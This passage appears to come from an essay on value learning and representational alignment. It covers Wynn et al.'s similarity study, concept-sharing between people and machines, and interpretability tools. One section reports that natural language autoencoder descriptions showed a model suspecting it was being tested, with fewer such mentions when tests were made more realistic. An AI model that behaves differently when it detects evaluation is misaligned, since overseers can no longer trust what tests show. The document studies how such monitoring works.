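The most direct evidence that agreement helps comes from Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, fairness and honesty.

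A simple learning program then had to find out which actions people rated highly. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose one of ten actions and received the average human rating of that action with a little noise added. It generalized from one action to another using a fixed table of similarities taken from one of 20 language models. *Representational alignment*, the correlation between a model's similarities and people's, ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the most aligned model was far from human.

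The program learned on 25 of the actions and then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback. The table shows how representational alignment correlated with its performance on the new actions. A bad action is one that people rated below 50.

| Quality | Correlation with average rating of chosen actions | Correlation with number of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 |
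| Integrity | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Alignment helped with nine of the ten qualities. Wynn and colleagues report no significant effect for difficulty, perhaps because what people find difficult varies so much. While the program was still learning, the correlations with average rating were weaker, between 0.08 and 0.36. For a few qualities, including morality, better-aligned programs took slightly more bad actions during learning. According to Wynn and colleagues, these were mostly actions just below the cutoff, and the same programs took far fewer very bad ones.

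The statistics call for some caution because Wynn and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for correlations of about 0.13, which would not be significant across 20 models. They presumably counted repeated runs with the same model as separate data points.

Their theory explains which similarities matter most. Suppose the program knows people's ratings y₁ and y₂ of two actions, on a scale where zero is neutral, and has to predict the rating of a third. In the simplest case, its prediction is

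c_new (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c_known)

where c_known is the similarity between the two known actions and c_new is the similarity of each to the new one. Say people rate both known actions −2, c_known is 0.5 and c_new is 0.6. The prediction is then −1.6. If the program puts c_new at 0.1, the prediction changes to about −0.3, and it will consider the new action nearly harmless. An error of the same size in c_known, putting it at 0, changes the prediction to −2.4, which is a smaller mistake. So it matters most that the machine and the person agree on how new situations resemble the ones they have already discussed.

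In a control experiment, Wynn and colleagues replaced the human ratings with the length of each description. Programs that used human similarity judgments then learned less well than programs that compared actions by length. Human-like representations therefore help with learning human values in particular, not with every task. In simulations, a badly misaligned program also did worse than one that ignored similarities.

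The benefit was much smaller when nine chat models chose the actions themselves. The correlation between alignment and average rating was only 0.10, mainly because most of these models rarely chose a bad action.

The program in these experiments received people's ratings directly, so it never had to work out what they had noticed. The results show that judging similarity as people do helps a learner extend correct feedback to new cases, but they don't show that it would stop the learner from misreading behavior.

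### When there is no word for it

Agreement so far has meant that the machine learns people's concepts. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim (2023) argues that people will also have to learn some of the machine's concepts. She compares the problem to explaining the Korean word *jeong*, an affection between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows with time. To convey it, she would have to tell her listener a lot about Korean culture. She expects the gap between people and machines to be wider than the gap between cultures, because machines don't share even our family ties or our wish to survive.

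Her evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. She and her colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and discarded the 96% they couldn't teach to another program. They then showed grandmasters what AlphaZero would do in certain positions. The players did better on new positions afterwards, although there were some concepts that none of them learned.

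Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for such concepts. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and use examples of preferred answers to adjust only the numbers that represent that word. They made words for human notions of an answer's length and diversity, and one for the model's own notion of a good answer.

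Hewitt and colleagues think the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as machines become better than people at more things, which counts against the hope that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. They also think a long description in existing words might do the job of a new word but would be clumsy, like having to describe a house every time we mention one.

Two new words could let Nina, the shopper who buys "natural" food, and her robot discuss the sugary bars without confusion. One would mean food without additives, and the other would mean food that is as good for her as she thought natural food was. But a word that the robot learns from her choices will mean whatever best explains those choices. If she has only ever bought the oats and the bars, the new word may mean "has the right label".

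Kim doesn't expect people and machines ever to share all their concepts, since even two people don't. She thinks we will have to choose which ones to learn. Similarly, a developer has to choose which concepts to check.

### What a check should measure

An overall similarity score is a poor basis for that choice. The 50 actions in the study by Wynn and colleagues form 1,225 pairs, and each action appears in only 49 of them, or 4%. A model could badly misunderstand an action that a robot must never take, with little effect on its score.

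A more useful test would check whether the learner can recover the features that determine the reward. Bobu and colleagues proposed a measure for robots that tests how well a simple conversion turns the robot's features into the person's. A developer could adapt it by restricting it to the features that determine the reward and giving more weight to the important ones. The test should also use new layouts, such as a table where someone has moved the laptop.

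The developer needs to know whether the learner's predictions hold when the person learns something or the setting changes. Testing only whether the learner recovers the features is not enough, because the naive observer at the curb would pass that test.

Suppose the reward-only learner has watched Alice make ten trips for fast food in cities where the bakery is behind an unlocked building. It assumes that she knows the doors are unlocked, so its odds that she prefers fast food are now 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one, and all its predictions have been correct. Someone then tells her about the doors, and she starts going to the bakery. The learner treats each of these trips as a slip, so it needs eleven of them before its odds favor the bakery. A developer who had written down the learner's predictions beforehand would have good reason to doubt its model after two, because the learner gave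 two bakery trips in a row a chance of one in a hundred. It is therefore better to reserve such trips for testing than to give them to the learner as more data.

### Isn't the check just more behavior?

All these checks rely on people's answers, ratings and choices, which a developer or machine must interpret. Someone who says that two movements are alike may be comparing only the speed of the robot's arm. If we need to share her concepts to interpret her behavior, we seem to need to share them to interpret her answers to a test of whether we do. Quine's translator has the same problem with "gavagai", because every question she asks the speaker can also be understood in more than one way.

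In practice, different kinds of evidence constrain one another, so a check doesn't have to start from nothing and the objection isn't decisive. Suppose Alice says she prefers the bakery, goes there after hearing about the doors, and went there last month in a city where both places were on the street. Anyone who still thinks she prefers fast food has to explain away all three by claiming that she misunderstood the question, was being polite, and made a slip last month. Each claim is possible, but together they are much less likely than the simpler explanation that she prefers the bakery.

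The chance that all the sources mislead us depends on whether they can go wrong together. If each of three sources would mislead us one time in five, and their errors are independent, all three will do so less than one time in a hundred. But if a wish to please the researcher distorts all three one time in ten, the chance can't fall below 10%, however carefully we question Alice. Politeness might affect both her answer and her trip after hearing about the doors, but it can't explain what she did last month, before anyone was studying her. Sources with different weaknesses are therefore more useful to a developer than a larger number of similar ones.

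This doesn't refute Quine, but if two interpretations of Alice fit everything she could ever say or do, a guide would take her to the same place whichever one it acted on.

### Can we read the concepts directly?

Researchers could avoid some of this interpretation if they could see which concepts a model is using. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a snapshot of the original model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated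 into English but not the answers.

The descriptions often contain false details, and nobody can directly check what the model "believed". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deal with this much as we dealt with Alice. To find out whether the descriptions can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, they compared inputs that should make it more or less suspicious. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for tests than for ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

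Successful reconstruction alone would not have been good evidence. A forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, reports an experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which researchers began the training with deliberately false descriptions. The resulting pair reconstructed the activity almost as well as a normally trained pair, scoring 0.68 against 0.70, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal pair's claims were plausible. For Anthropic's much larger model, the post gives figures of 64% for claims about the general theme and 24% for claims about details. Two systems can evidently pass information to each other in words without using the words as we do. Similarly, the recovery test shows that the information is there, but not that the machine uses it as the person would.

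Kim describes an earlier warning of this kind. Researchers replaced a network's learned settings with random ones, and popular methods for highlighting the parts of an image that the network relied on still gave nearly the same picture.

Tools for reading a model's concepts are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its reasoning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual units inside a model can detect harmful text without any labeled examples. The units did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels, so a developer can rely on fewer human judgments but will usually lose some accuracy.

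The laboratories now expect less from this work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain its models completely to safety work that should produce results within about 18 months. The team sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect internal activity directly, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025.

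Even a perfect reading of a model would cover only the model, not the person it observes. For a model watching the street, it could show whether the model represented the possibility that the woman was unaware of the bike lane, but not whether she actually was.

### A procedure and what it costs

A developer building a guide for people like Alice could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which features the reward depends on and where a mistake about them would do the most harm. Here they might be which café someone would rather reach and how much she minds walking through other people's buildings.
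2. Test whether the system can recover these features in new places, by asking people to compare concrete cases.
3. Have the system keep several explanations of people's behavior, including some in which they missed something, and look for situations where the explanations predict different choices.
4. Write down the predictions, then create some of those situations, for instance by telling people about a door.
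5. Compare the results with a source that has different weaknesses, such as old records of trips.
6. If a prediction fails, revise the features or the explanations and test again with new people. If the predictions hold, let the guide act on the reward in similar places and ask before acting elsewhere.

Rating actions on a few chosen features takes fewer judgments than comparing the actions in pairs. Wynn and colleagues needed 28,000 similarity judgments to cover 50 actions, compared with about 10,000 ratings for all ten qualities. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of actions, so covering 500 actions in the same way would take about 20,000 people instead of 200. At that scale, asking people directly what they value would take less work.

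Telling people things is inexpensive, but it works only once per person, so each revision needs new participants. It also needs a comparison group who haven't been told yet, and the delay can harm them. A few more weeks of mediocre coffee would do little harm, but if the system were learning who wants federal financial support, the comparison group would include eligible people who were losing money because they didn't know about it. The developer could tell everyone before the application deadline, some earlier than others, and compare what they did in the meantime.
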